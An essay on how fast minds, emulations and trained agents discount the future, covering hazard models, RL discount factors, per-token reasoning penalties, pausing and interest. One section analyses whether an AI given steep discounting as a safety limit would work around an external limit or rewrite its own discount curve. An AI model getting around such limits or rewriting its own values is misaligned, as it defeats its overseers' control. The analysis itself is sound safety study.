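Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains the derivation. Suppose the bird thinks the hazard λ could be any positive number, with probability density (1/k)·exp(−λ/k). Low hazards are then more likely than high ones, and the average is k. For each possible λ, the berries survive a time t with probability exp(−λt). Averaging over all of them gives

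∫₀^∞ (1/k)·exp(−λ/k)·exp(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

which is the hyperbolic curve. The discount rate falls with delay because survival is evidence. As Said puts it, if a deal is still alive after 80 months, its hazard is probably low, and it will probably be alive after 100.

This makes a large difference over long delays. If the woman in the freezer thinks the yearly hazard averages 1 percent but could be much lower or higher, her chance of waking after a thousand years is 1/11, or about 9 percent. That is about two thousand times what it would be if she knew the hazard was exactly 1 percent.

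A fast mind gathers this evidence sooner about internal hazards than about external ones. A year without a war or a power failure is one year's evidence about those hazards, however much the mind thinks in the meantime. But at s = 1,000, the same year contains a thousand subjective years in which the mind could have failed from within and didn't. Suppose its initial estimate of m averages 0.01 percent per subjective year, distributed as in Sozou's model. After ten clock years without a failure, its estimate is k/(1 + 10,000k) with k = 0.0001, which is 0.005 percent. If h is known to be 1 percent per clock year, the combined rate has fallen from 11 percent to 6 percent per clock year. A fast mind can therefore become more patient about outcomes at fixed dates just by surviving, and much sooner than a slow mind with the same initial uncertainty about m.

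Dasgupta and Maskin object that Sozou's model can't explain why people change their minds as a date approaches. They borrow an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most of us would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but when April 1 comes we tend to put it off. On Sozou's model, a person still facing the task in late March has learned that it is unlikely to go away, so she should discount the later pain less than before and be even more determined to finish on April 1.

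Their own explanation depends on when rewards arrive. The blackbird can watch either the raspberries or a bush of blackberries, which have more calories but will probably ripen later. Either might ripen early. Each day that neither ripens makes waiting less attractive, and the blackberries lose more of their appeal because their reward is larger. So the bird may start at the blackberries and sensibly switch to the raspberries later. When it switches depends on the fruit and the crows, so a bird with a faster mind would switch on the same day.

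### Extinction risk as a source of impatience

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, calculate how much people should discount if their only reason is that they, or everyone, may die. If the date of extinction is known, it adds nothing to the discount rate before that date. A mind that is certain to lose power on December 31 has no reason to prefer a pleasure in March to the same pleasure in October, though it can expect none in January. This amends the comment on Cannell's essay, because the expected length of life alone does not produce a discount rate without uncertainty about when the end will come.

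When the date is unknown, a selfish person's discount rate is roughly the sum of the individual death rate and the extinction risk, and she has no reason to distinguish between them. But if she cares about her descendants as much as herself, and births in her family replace deaths, someone she cares about will be there to enjoy whatever she postpones, so her discount rate depends only on the extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner call this hedging.

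A software mind could hedge in a similar way by keeping backup copies on separate machines. If the copies fail independently and it replaces each one that fails, most of the ten points of internal hazard in the earlier example could disappear. The risks of a flaw shared by all the copies and of an event that destroys every machine at once would remain. The mind would also have to care about its copies' futures as its own, as the parents in the model care about their children's.

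Growiec and Prettner conclude that if people come to believe extinction is more likely, they become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. When the risk is permanent, a simple calculation supports them by showing that the same proportional cut in risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Suppose a population values each year of existence equally and faces a constant extinction risk of M per year, so that it can expect to last 1/M more years. Cutting a 1 percent risk by a tenth raises its expected future from 100 years to 111, while cutting a 10 percent risk by a tenth raises it from 10 years to about 11.

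The paradox weakens if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 10 percent this year and 1 percent a year afterwards. Cutting this year's risk to 1 percent adds a 9 percent chance of reaching a future worth about a hundred years, a gain of roughly nine years. The same one-year cut would gain far less if the risk were 10 percent in every later year. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for cases where people believe an intervention would lower the risk.

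At s = 1,000, an extinction risk of 1 percent a year is only 0.001 percent per subjective year. A neutral fast mind that depended on human civilisation for its power would still discount outcomes one clock year away for this risk as much as a human does. The discount depends on beliefs about the risk, as Growiec and Prettner stress, and beliefs about an event that has never happened are speculative. The fast mind could spend a thousand subjective years reconsidering its estimate while only one clock year of new evidence arrived.

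### How much of human impatience hazards explain

The hazard account leaves much of human discounting unexplained. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments that put adults' average discount rate at about 33 percent a year, though that estimate is very uncertain. If mortality alone produced that rate, the average participant would expect to live about three more years. Participants' doubts about whether the experimenters would pay may explain part of the gap. Macroeconomic models usually assume a rate of about 5 percent, which would still be a high annual death rate for anyone of working age.

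Sullivan's explanation is evolutionary. According to Campbell's review, she thinks our ancestors did better if they reacted most strongly to what they could control, and they could control the near future more than the distant one. Dasgupta and Maskin likewise suppose that evolution gave animals and people urges suited to the average situation, and that these urges mislead them when the timing is unusual.

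A copied human running at s = 1,000 would presumably keep urges that evolved in a world where three years of thinking came with three years of danger. If those urges respond to how much time she experiences, she might discount a promise for tomorrow as though it had nearly three years in which to fail. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, she would discount it by 2.7 percent when the actual risk was 0.003 percent.

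## The view that design or training decides which clock counts

A software copy of a human would keep that person's impatience, because it runs the same processes as their brain. A robot's controller isn't copied from a brain, so it has only the attitudes to delay that its designers or training gave it. On this view, how an artificial agent discounts the future is part of its objective, and we can't infer its patience from its speed alone.

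Suppose a designer could write the objective by hand. An outcome arrives after t wall-clock seconds, during which the agent takes k steps of processing. She could give the outcome the weight

exp(−at − bk)

with any a and b she liked. With b = 0 the agent discounts by the wall clock, and with a = 0 it discounts by its own processing. If both are zero it is neutral about time. At n steps per second, its discount rate per second is a + bn, so its speed affects its patience only if the designer made b something other than zero. The formula resembles the one for hazards, h + s(m + δ), but h and m are chances that something will go wrong, and a mind can be mistaken about them. The numbers a and b describe what the agent wants, so it has nothing to be mistaken about.

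### Waiting without minding

In the comments on *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a complaint that Cannell had treated AIs like bored humans led to a discussion of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible. One reader wrote that it would bear any burden and wait any length of time for more paperclips. Another asked why waiting would be a burden, since nobody had put subjective waiting time into its utility function, the formula that ranks outcomes for it. Someone else joked that the machine is on a deadline because every millisecond brings the heat death of the universe closer. The reply was that "One day is one day, whether or not it feels like a century." A deadline gives the machine the same reason to hurry however fast it thinks.

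Cannell replied that his case against expansion was based on opportunity cost, not patience, and he offered to delete his sentence about how long interstellar travel would feel to a fast mind. So the two sides did not really disagree about whether speed makes a mind impatient.

The paperclip example doesn't settle much, though, because an imaginary agent has whatever utility function its inventor gives it. One participant in the thread doubted that maximisers of such simple patterns are a large enough share of possible minds to deserve much attention. The agents people build get most of their behaviour from training, which often includes a discount measured in steps. An engineer may set that discount without thinking about patience, so the agent could end up discounting by a clock that nobody chose.

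### Steps and seconds

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and the training algorithm changes the agent so that it collects more of them. The algorithm usually multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. One technical reason for discounting is that an agent that runs forever could otherwise collect an infinite total, which would make its options impossible to compare. With discounting, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to only 1/(1 − γ).

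The same expression gives a rule of thumb for the planning horizon, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. The 1 percent threshold used earlier gives a longer horizon of 458 steps, because a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37 percent of its value.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish algorithmic time, the number of steps an agent has taken, from physical time in the world it acts on. If each step lasts δt seconds, k steps take k·δt seconds. For a controller, algorithmic time is the nearest thing to subjective time, and shortening δt speeds it up. An agent with a discount factor γ = 0.99 looks about 100 steps ahead, which is 10 seconds at 10 steps a second but only 0.1 seconds at 1,000 steps a second. Tallec and colleagues describe such an agent as "increasingly short-sighted" as its steps get shorter.

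Their correction sets a discount factor γ per second and discounts each step by γ^δt, where δt is the step's length in seconds. The agent with a factor of 0.99 per step at 10 steps a second discounts by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, over a second. To keep that rate at 1,000 steps a second, its factor per step must be 0.904^0.001, or about 0.9999. Its horizon is then 10,000 steps, which is again 10 seconds.

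| Steps per second | Horizon if γ stays at 0.99 per step | γ per step that keeps the physical horizon | Horizon after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 0.99 | 10 seconds |
| 100 | 1 second | 0.999 | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.1 seconds | 0.9999 | 10 seconds |

An engineer who speeds up a controller a hundredfold and retrains it with the old γ has therefore made it discount by subjective time, perhaps without noticing. Changing γ to 0.9999 would make it discount by clock time instead.

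The retraining matters because a finished controller is a network that turns observations into actions, and running it faster doesn't redo the weighing of the future that took place in training. Like the software woman choosing her cake, it would act as before in a simulation that ran equally fast. In the real world it would see less change between steps than it saw in training, and it might behave badly for that reason alone.

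Speed can also cause failures that look like impatience. Tallec and colleagues trained controllers for simulated pendulums and walking bodies at several step lengths. Even with an adjusted discount factor, a standard method did worse at short steps on two of the bodies and became more erratic on the pendulum. They attribute this to the way such methods learn, which is by estimating how good each action is if the agent takes it for one step and acts well afterwards. Steering the wrong way for a thousandth of a second hardly matters, so the differences between actions become small enough for errors in the network's estimates to hide them. Such an agent might seem reckless although its horizon was still ten seconds. The team's own method, which learns those differences separately and rescales them, did better on most of the bodies, but not clearly on all of them.

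Other settings count steps too. Many agents learn from a store of recent experience that holds a fixed number of steps. A store of a million steps covers 28 hours at 10 steps a second but only 17 minutes at 1,000, so the faster agent learns from a much shorter period of clock time unless someone enlarges the store.

The other approach is to state the discount in seconds from the start. De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* that a factor of 0.5 per second sounds steep, but for a robot that samples its surroundings every 30 milliseconds it is about 0.98 per step. A discount per second is also easier to apply when steps vary in length. They simulated a motor reaching for a target, with steps meant to last 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds but varied at random. One step in a hundred lasted about a second, to imitate a communication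 error. Their factor of 0.25 per second comes to 0.95 over a normal 40-millisecond step and 0.25 over a one-second stall. A discount per step would have been the same for both.

De Asis and Sutton tested whether to discount a reward for the step in which it arrives as well as for the steps before. Doing so never made the motor perform worse and sometimes made it perform much better. Every agent in the experiment discounted by elapsed time, so the experiment did not compare discounting by seconds with discounting by steps.

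With a discount factor of 0.25 per second, a reward loses half its value for every half second of delay. That is too steep for a person's everyday tasks, but it suits a motor whose whole task lasts four seconds. Engineers often choose γ because it makes learning work, so it need not reflect anyone's view of how much the future matters.

### Discounting by the token

A language model produces text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to make that reasoning shorter because tokens cost money and time. They trained models on mathematics problems with the reward

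R = γᴷ·rₑ + r_f

where K is the number of reasoning tokens, rₑ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r_f is a reward for correct formatting. A correct answer therefore earns less the longer the model thinks before giving it. They compared these models with others that they had trained without the discount. Llama 3 8B, Phi-4 and the two Qwen models in the table are language models of modest size. GSM8K is a set of grade-school problems, MATH is harder, and the last two tests come from competitions.

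| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
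| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

The discounted models wrote between 13 and 37 percent fewer tokens in these tests and were about as accurate. Phi-4's gain on AIME amounts to only one or two more correct answers, because the contest has just 30 problems a year. The near-equal accuracy is partly due to the choice of γ, since the researchers tried several values and reported the one that gave the shortest answers among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. The table therefore shows how much reasoning these models could do without. When Ayoub and colleagues varied γ for a smaller model, lower values, which discount more steeply, kept shortening its answers but could also make it less accurate. They also had to penalise fast changes during training, because a model that changes too quickly under a discount can learn to stop early and forget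 how to reason.

Their theory explains why a mild discount is harmless. When γ is close to 1, a model that succeeds with probability p after an average of L tokens earns roughly

p·(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

As γ approaches 1, the second factor also approaches 1, so the model does best by being right as often as possible and using length only to choose between equally accurate ways of reasoning. How close γ has to be to 1 for this to hold depends on the problem.

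Suppose a model can give a quick answer with 100 tokens of reasoning and an 80 percent chance of being right, or a careful one with 400 tokens and a 90 percent chance. With a per-token discount factor of γ = 0.9999, the careful answer is worth 0.86 and the quick one 0.79. At γ = 0.999, the careful answer is worth 0.60 and the quick one 0.72. The two are equal at about γ = 0.9996, so a change in the fourth decimal place of γ can determine which answer is worth more.

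A per-token discount counts units of thought, so the hardware's speed has no effect on it. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second, and an engineer moves it to hardware a hundred times faster and retrains it. With a discount of 0.999 per token, the quick answer still beats the careful one, 0.72 to 0.60. But the engineer could have set the discount at 0.95 per second, which is about the same as 0.999 per token at the old speed and would have led to the same choice on the old hardware. On the new hardware, the careful answer takes 0.08 seconds instead of 8, and it wins by 0.90 to 0.80. A faster model therefore has reason to think more before it answers if its discount is per second, but not if it is per token.

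The per-token discount is not obviously a form of impatience. Ayoub and colleagues note that it works like a small penalty for each token, and someone who writes short telegrams because the post office charges by the word needn't be in a hurry. Their clock also runs only during reasoning, although both subjective time and clock time would continue through the final answer. The engineers chose this design because it worked better. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by between half a point and one point, because the models sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

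### Whether the training discount becomes the agent's own

An agent trained with a discount may not care less about later things. In Q-learning, the family of methods Tallec and colleagues studied, the network estimates discounted future reward and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Its choices therefore follow γ directly, at least in situations like those it trained on. With the language models, by contrast, γ is used only to calculate rewards during training, and the trained model doesn't have to multiply anything by γᴷ.

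A model that reasons briefly about mathematics may have learned to skip needless checking, to dislike long answers in general, or to value earlier outcomes more than later ones. All three would earn the same rewards on the training problems, so we can't tell from the rewards which one the model learned. A task that offers a larger reward for idling for a thousand steps could test for the third, because only a preference for earlier outcomes would give the model a reason to refuse. Some experimenters have asked language models to choose between money now and money later.

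Taking the training discount literally gives absurd results over long periods. At 50 tokens a second, a model running nonstop would write 4.3 million tokens in a day. With γ = 0.9999 per token, an outcome tomorrow would have a weight of exp(−432), effectively zero. Yet a model trained this way might give sensible advice about a pension, because algebra problems a few hundred tokens long don't teach it how to weigh next year. I expect a training discount to shape an agent's behaviour over delays about as long as those in its training, and to predict little about its behaviour over longer ones.

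This weakens the claim that designers decide which clock counts. They choose what training rewards, but the agent ends up with whatever preferences training happens to produce. Neither the agent's speed nor the γ in its training settings is enough to establish which clock it discounts by.

### Whether an impatient agent would make itself patient

Someone on a discussion forum once proposed giving an AI a much shorter discount half-life than ours, so that developers could test a powerful prototype that had little interest in long-term schemes. Whether this would make the AI safe depends first on whether it would stay impatient, and then on how much harm an impatient agent can do quickly. One reader objected that a competent AI would notice that the limit was thwarting its goals and would work to remove it. The proposer replied that the discounting would be part of the goals, so an AI that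 cares about results now wouldn't make itself more patient, because then it wouldn't get results now.

The reply is right about an agent whose impatience is part of its objective. Suppose its discounting has a half-life of one hour, and it can either make 100 paperclips now or spend an hour improving its machine and then make 150. The 150 are worth only 75 to it now, so it makes the 100. If it first rewrote itself to be patient, it would wait for the 150, which by its present standards would be a loss equivalent to 25 paperclips now, so it has no reason to make that change.

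The objection does apply to a limit outside the agent's objective. Suppose the agent is patient but a separate program blocks any plan that takes more than half an hour. The agent values the 150 paperclips at 150, so the block leaves it 50 worse off and gives it a reason to get around the limit. The reader later added that an AI that performs poorly may also be replaced by one that performs better. An impatient agent could be replaced this way even if it is content with its goals.

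An impatient agent also has little reason to defend its impatience. Suppose someone offers it one paperclip now in exchange for making it patient from this time tomorrow. Tomorrow is twenty-four half-lives away, so outcomes from then on count for at most about one part in 17 million. The agent should accept unless it expects to lose more than 17 million paperclips from the change, valued as of tomorrow. So although it wouldn't choose patience on its own, it would accept the change for a very small reward.

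All of this assumes that the agent is time-consistent, which Strotz proved requires an exponential discount curve. An agent with any other discount curve based on distance from the present can foresee that it will disagree with its later self, so it has a reason to rewrite itself now.

An agent that rewrites its own discounting wouldn't necessarily end up with an exponential curve. A commenter on *against discount rates*, a LessWrong post, imagined an agent that gives full weight to benefits in the coming year, half weight to benefits in the ninety-nine years after that, and no weight to anything later. If it can modify itself, it will want to measure those periods from the moment of modification instead of from a moving "now". If it does so on January 1, 2030, its rolling hundred-year horizon becomes a fixed end date, and in 2125 it will still give half weight to benefits in 2129 and none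 to benefits in 2131.

A hyperbolic agent that did the same would gradually become patient. With the curve from the first section (α = 0.2 per day), an unmodified agent always values tomorrow's reward 17 percent less than today's. If the agent instead fixes today the weight it gives each future date, then in thirty days it will discount a one-day delay by only 2.8 percent, and in a year by 0.27 percent. A designer who relied on hyperbolic impatience as a safeguard would lose most of it within a month, through a change the agent made for its own reasons.

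Training could easily produce a curve that isn't exponential. Suppose an agent was trained with both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.999, and its discount weights end up as the average of the two exponential curves. It discounts the next step by about 5 percent, but a hundred steps ahead it discounts each further step by about 0.1 percent. By then the steep curve contributes almost nothing, much as the dangerous hazards drop out of Sozou's average. Like the hyperbolic agent, this one would have a reason to fix its weights by date.

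Even an agent with the right curve might copy it imperfectly when it rewrote itself for other reasons, such as fixing a bug. If each rewrite lengthened its half-life by 1 percent, a hundred rewrites would make the half-life 2.7 times as long. An agent at s = 1,000 could complete a hundred rewrites in far less clock time than a slow one.

The designer also has to specify which clock the half-life refers to. On a controller that takes 10 steps a second, she could program a half-life of one hour as 36,000 steps. If the agent then ran on hardware that takes 1,000 steps a second, its half-life would be 36 seconds. If the proposer is right that such an agent would keep its objective unchanged, it would have no reason to restore the one-hour half-life.

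## Pausing, changing speed, and lending between fast and slow minds

An engineer can stop an agent and restart it later, which makes it easy to test which clock the agent discounts by. Suppose we offer a mind running at s = 1,000 either 60 units of something it wants now or 100 units in one wall-clock year. We then repeat the offer, but let the mind switch itself off until the year is over. Suppose also that pausing is safe and has no other downside, and that the mind has nothing else to do.

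| How the mind discounts | Value of the 100 if it stays awake | Value of the 100 if it sleeps | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% per subjective year | almost nothing | 100 | the 60 if awake, the 100 if asleep |
| 3% per wall-clock year | 97 | 97 | the 100 both times |
| 60% per wall-clock year | 55 | 55 | the 60 both times |
| Not at all | 100 | 100 | the 100 both times |

Only the subjective discounter changes its choice. The mind in the third row is also impatient, but sleep doesn't help it because calendar time passes at the same rate while it sleeps. An agent that discounts by its own processing steps would behave like the mind in the first row, since it takes no steps while it is off.

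The subjective discounter can also slow down instead of stopping completely. If it slows to speed s for the year, the 100 units are worth 100·exp(−0.03s) to it, which is more than 60 at any speed below about 17. If it can choose its speed, it can therefore choose how patient to be about anything with a fixed date.

### Manipulation, or sleeping through a flight

One participant in an online discussion of cryonics concluded from this that someone who wants future rewards to matter more should have herself frozen or greatly slow down her software copy. The participant added that people in general should manipulate their subjective time to get the best discounted rewards.

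Pausing spares a mind the experience of waiting, much as sleeping through a night flight spares a passenger the discomfort of sitting in her seat. This can sound like cheating, but the passenger isn't fooling herself about how far she has to travel. *Age-Induced Acceleration of Time* (Lemoine, 2015) starts from the same idea, that people dislike waiting and that how much they dislike it depends on how long the wait feels. If this is why a mind discounts the future, a pause removes what it disliked about the wait.

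The comparison works less well for goals outside the mind. The forester's fast copy gives almost no weight to an oak wood fifty years away, but she would give it full weight if she switched herself off for those years. If the grown wood is worth 100 units to her, she should be willing to give up nearly 100 units for the pause, although it would change her evaluation of the wood and not how the trees grow.

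By the same reasoning, a mind should speed up before something bad happens to it. Suppose an emulated man must have a painful operation in five days. At s = 1,000 and a discount rate of 3 percent per subjective year, he gives the pain a weight of 0.66. At s = 1,000,000 the operation is 13,700 subjective years away and he gives the pain practically no weight. He might well want those extra years for their own sake, but it is harder to believe that they make the pain matter less. A defender of subjective discounting has to accept that they do, along with the more attractive case of the flight.

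These choices don't make the mind inconsistent if it discounts exponentially and knows what speeds it will run at. It then ranks its options the same way before and after the pause, so no later self regrets having paused.

### Changing speed partway through a plan

A mind that doesn't foresee its own changes of speed can deeply regret its earlier choices. Suppose a software woman running at s = 1 starts saving for a house she will buy in ten years. At a discount rate of 3 percent per subjective year, the house has a weight of 0.74. Five years later, her computer speeds her up to s = 1,000. The house is now 5,000 subjective years away and its weight is exp(−150), so she spends the money on something else. Had she known about the speed-up from the start, she would have given the house almost no weight and never begun saving.

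Lemoine analyses a similar problem in humans, who commonly report that the years pass faster as they get older. In his model, a calendar year feels shorter to an older person, which has the same effect on discounting as slowing her mind, so she becomes more patient with age. People who foresee this change keep to their plans only if they discount exponentially, as Strotz's theorem would lead one to expect. People who assume that time will always feel as it does now can keep to their plans only if they discount hyperbolically or don't discount at all.

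The second result is easiest to see in a special case. Let a wait from age a to age t feel as long as its proportion of the life so far, so that its felt length is τ = (t − a)/a. Let the discount rate per unit of felt time be κ/(1 + τ), which is hyperbolic. Since 1 + τ = t/a, this rate equals κa/t. One clock year feels like 1/a units, so the rate per clock year is

(κa/t)·(1/a) = κ/t.

The person's present age has dropped out because getting closer to a date makes a hyperbolic discounter more impatient about it, getting older makes her more patient, and in this case the two changes cancel exactly. A software mind would get the same cancellation if it slowed down in inverse proportion to its age, but not from an arbitrary speed-up. Lemoine's model concerns felt duration, so applying it to s assumes that a mind discounts according to its processing, as he supposes people discount according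 to felt duration.

### What a pause still costs

Real pauses have drawbacks and risks for every mind, whichever clock it uses. The first drawback is lost time. If a mind at s = 1,000 will lose its power supply in fifty wall-clock years, sleeping for one of them takes away 1,000 of its 50,000 remaining subjective years. A mind that is neutral about time would count that as a fiftieth of its future. An impatient mind can sleep more readily than a patient one. If it discounts at 3 percent per subjective year, it would hardly notice the loss, because it loses the last 1,000 years, which already had a weight of about exp(−1,470).

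A paused mind may still wake to find its job gone. *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), gives the most detailed description of an imagined economy of emulated people, or ems. Working ems there typically run at about a thousand times human speed, and those who run slower suffer because their jobs change before their careers end. If that economy doubled every month, a worker who slept for a year would wake to find it 4,096 times as large.

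A paused mind is also exposed to whatever happens during the pause. Hanson expects retired ems to slow down, because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, which makes slow retirement very cheap. But he also expects instability in the fast society around them to limit how long they last.

Pausing is a greater disadvantage when a mind has rivals. One participant in the cryonics discussion said he would have an advantage in chess if he could make all his moves before his opponent made any. A mind that sleeps for eight hours gives a rival at s = 1,000 eleven subjective months to act without a response. This matters far more to someone negotiating a contract than to someone waiting for a parcel.

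*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains Hanson's reasoning about how slowly it is worth running an em. Halving an em's speed roughly halves the computing it needs, but storing its brain in memory costs the same. Once memory is the main expense, slowing down further saves little. From estimates of the brain's storage and computing, Hanson put that point somewhere between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle guess of one ten-billionth. At the middle guess, an em would experience a thousand years as about three seconds. Grace comments that immortality at these speeds looks a lot like dying.

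### Interest on a moving ship

While a mind is paused, its savings earn interest, and the bank has to know how much time has passed. Paul Krugman answered a version of this question in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, which he wrote in 1978, published in 2010, and called "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject." The paper is about merchants who carry goods between planets at nearly the speed of light. Less time passes on the ship than on the planets, so it isn't obvious how many years of interest the profit on a cargo should cover.

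Suppose the merchant lives on a planet called Trantor and Earth is eight light years away. At 80 percent of the speed of light, a round trip takes 20 years by the planets' clocks and 12 by the ship's. Fitting out and loading the ship costs 100 credits, and the interest rate on both planets is 5 percent. If the merchant counts planetary years, the voyage must bring in 265 credits to be worth making. If the merchant counts ship years, 180 is enough. A cargo that sells for 200 credits would be worth carrying only if the merchant counts ship years.

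Krugman decides between them by considering opportunity cost. Instead of sending the ship, the merchant could have bought a bond on Trantor, which would be worth 265 credits when the ship returned, however little time had passed on board. The voyage that earns 200 is therefore a bad investment, even for a merchant who travels with the cargo and comes home only 12 years older. Krugman's First Fundamental Theorem of Interstellar Trade states that interest on goods in transit should be calculated using clocks in the planets' common frame of reference, not clocks on the ships.

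A merchant who moves to Earth for good won't be back to collect the bond. Krugman answers that the merchant can sell it on Earth to someone travelling the other way, who will pay a price that reflects what it will be worth when they arrive. This works only if people travel in both directions, shippers compete and investors forecast prices perfectly. A similar argument about sending goods out, investing the proceeds and bringing goods back leads to a second theorem, that interest rates on the two planets will be equal.

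A fast mind is in the opposite position to the merchant, because its clock runs ahead of the bank's. If a mind at s = 1,000 lends $100 for a wall-clock year and asks for 3 percent per subjective year, it is asking for about a thousand trillion dollars. No borrower can turn $100 into that much in a year, and a human will lend the same money for $5 in interest. The mind may feel that it has waited a thousand years, but the bond it could have bought instead pays by the calendar.

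Krugman's theorem therefore settles which clock applies to prices, but not which applies to preferences. The merchant who buys the bond and travels anyway earns about 8 percent per year of their own life, because the bond pays 5 percent per planetary year and fewer years pass on the ship. A mind running at s = 1,000 earns 0.005 percent per subjective year on the same bond. Both figures are r/s, where r is the wall-clock interest rate and s is the number of subjective years per wall-clock year, which is 0.6 on the ship.

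### How cheap pausing could cap the interest rate

Cowen, writing about Krugman's paper, asked whether someone could leave a penny in a savings account, take a very fast spaceflight and come back a billionaire. At 5 percent a year this would take about 520 years, most of which the traveller would not experience. He suggested that in such a world the real interest rate could not exceed the cost of the fuel needed to send people into the future.

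Suppose savings earn 5 percent a year and skipping a year on a spaceship costs 2 percent of a person's savings. Anyone who dislikes only the waiting gains 3 percent for each year she skips. More people would save and fly, and their deposits would push the interest rate down to nearly 2 percent. Software minds could skip time by pausing, and would pay for storage instead of fuel. If storing a paused mind costs almost nothing, minds that discount by subjective time would lend at almost no interest.

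Taken literally, this means that a woman who discounts by subjective time and can pause for free always does better by sleeping one more year. Waking later feels no different and her account will be 5 percent larger, so she never has a reason to wake up. In practice she would have one, because each year brings some risk that she won't wake at all, and another 5 percent means less to her the richer she is.

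Cowen's cap also depends on there being few enough savers. Interest comes from people using the money to build things, and he asked whether savings accounts would still pay anything if everyone got into a fast spaceship. He also asked how the price of robots would affect this. If robots could run the factories while everyone slept, the accounts might keep paying. Otherwise wages would rise as workers left, until some people found it worthwhile to stay awake. A ticket costs the same for a traveller with a penny in the bank as for one with a billion dollars, so the rich would be the first to find the trip worthwhile.

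### How much a fast mind would save

Now suppose a mind stays awake at a constant speed and has to decide how much to spend and when. Let c be its spending per subjective year. An extra dollar matters less to someone who already spends a lot, and economists often model this by valuing the extra dollar at c^(−η). If η = 1, doubling the mind's spending halves the value of an extra dollar, and if η = 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.

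The mind can put a dollar aside for a short subjective interval dτ. Only dτ/s of wall-clock time passes, so the dollar grows to 1 + (r/s)dτ. The mind discounts whatever it buys at the end by a factor of 1 − ρdτ. If its spending grows at a rate g per subjective year, it will also be slightly richer by then, which multiplies the value of an extra dollar by 1 − ηg·dτ. The plan is as good as possible when moving a dollar forward or back no longer helps, which requires

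(1 + (r/s)dτ)(1 − ρdτ)(1 − ηg·dτ) = 1.

For a very short interval, this reduces to r/s − ρ − ηg = 0, so

g = (r/s − ρ)/η.

With s = 1 it is the standard rule for human savers. The commentary *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* sets out Ramsey's 1928 version, in which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls in proportion to the return on capital. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that some form of this rule is central to all dynamic macroeconomics, and that it makes the interest rate higher when people discount more steeply or expect faster growth. Earlier work has also let people plan in subjective time. Bailey (2007) modelled consumers who do this and then converted their saving back into calendar time, and Aadland and Shaffer (2010), in *Time Compression*, put perceived time into a standard model of saving over a lifetime. Both papers are about how fast time seems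 to pass for people, whose brains all run at about the same speed.

The table uses an interest rate of 5 percent per wall-clock year, ρ = 3 percent per subjective year and η = 1.

| Speed s | Interest per subjective year | Growth of spending per subjective year | Growth of spending per wall-clock year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | +47% | +4.7% |
| 1 | 5% | +2% | +2% |
| 1.67 | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5% | −2.5% | −25% |
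| 1,000 | 0.005% | −2.995% | −2,995% |

The break-even speed is r/ρ, or about 1.7, so a mind only twice as fast as a human would already be spending down its capital. A mind at s = 1,000 spends 3 percent of its wealth each subjective year and earns almost nothing on the rest, so its wealth halves every 23 subjective years, or eight and a half clock days. With η = 2 the halving takes 17 clock days. η affects how fast the mind spends down its wealth, but not the break-even speed.

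A mind at s = 1,000 that discounts at 3 percent per wall-clock year has a ρ of 0.003 percent per subjective year, and its spending grows by 2 percent per wall-clock year, like a human's. If a second mind on identical hardware started with the same savings but discounted at 3 percent per subjective year, it would have about 8 percent of them left after a wall-clock month, while the first would have slightly more than it started with.

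Patience alone wouldn't let a fast mind live on its investments. One participant in the cryonics discussion noted that a sped-up copy may need a larger endowment to pay its subjective monthly cable bill, since interest accrues in calendar time. If a subjective year costs $1,000 and the bank pays 5 percent, a mind at s = 1 can live on the interest from $20,000, but a mind at s = 1,000 needs $20 million. At a hundredth of human speed, $200 would be enough, which also shows why retirement is cheap in Hanson's economy.

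### If the whole economy speeds up

An interest rate of 5 percent comes from a human economy, and rates might be far higher in an economy full of fast minds. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that, by his rough estimate, an em economy would double about every month, while ours takes about fifteen years. Monthly doubling is a continuous growth rate of about 830 percent a year. An em at s = 1,000 would experience that as 0.83 percent per subjective year, less than a fifth of the 4.6 percent a year that humans get from a fifteen-year doubling.

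If the interest rate matched the growth rate, the break-even speed for a mind with a ρ of 3 percent would rise from 1.7 to about 280. The typical em would still spend its savings. In his book, Hanson writes of the economy doubling every few weeks. If it doubled every two weeks, savings would earn an em at s = 1,000 only 1.8 percent per subjective year, which is still below ρ. The economy would have to double about every eight days before that em had a reason to save.

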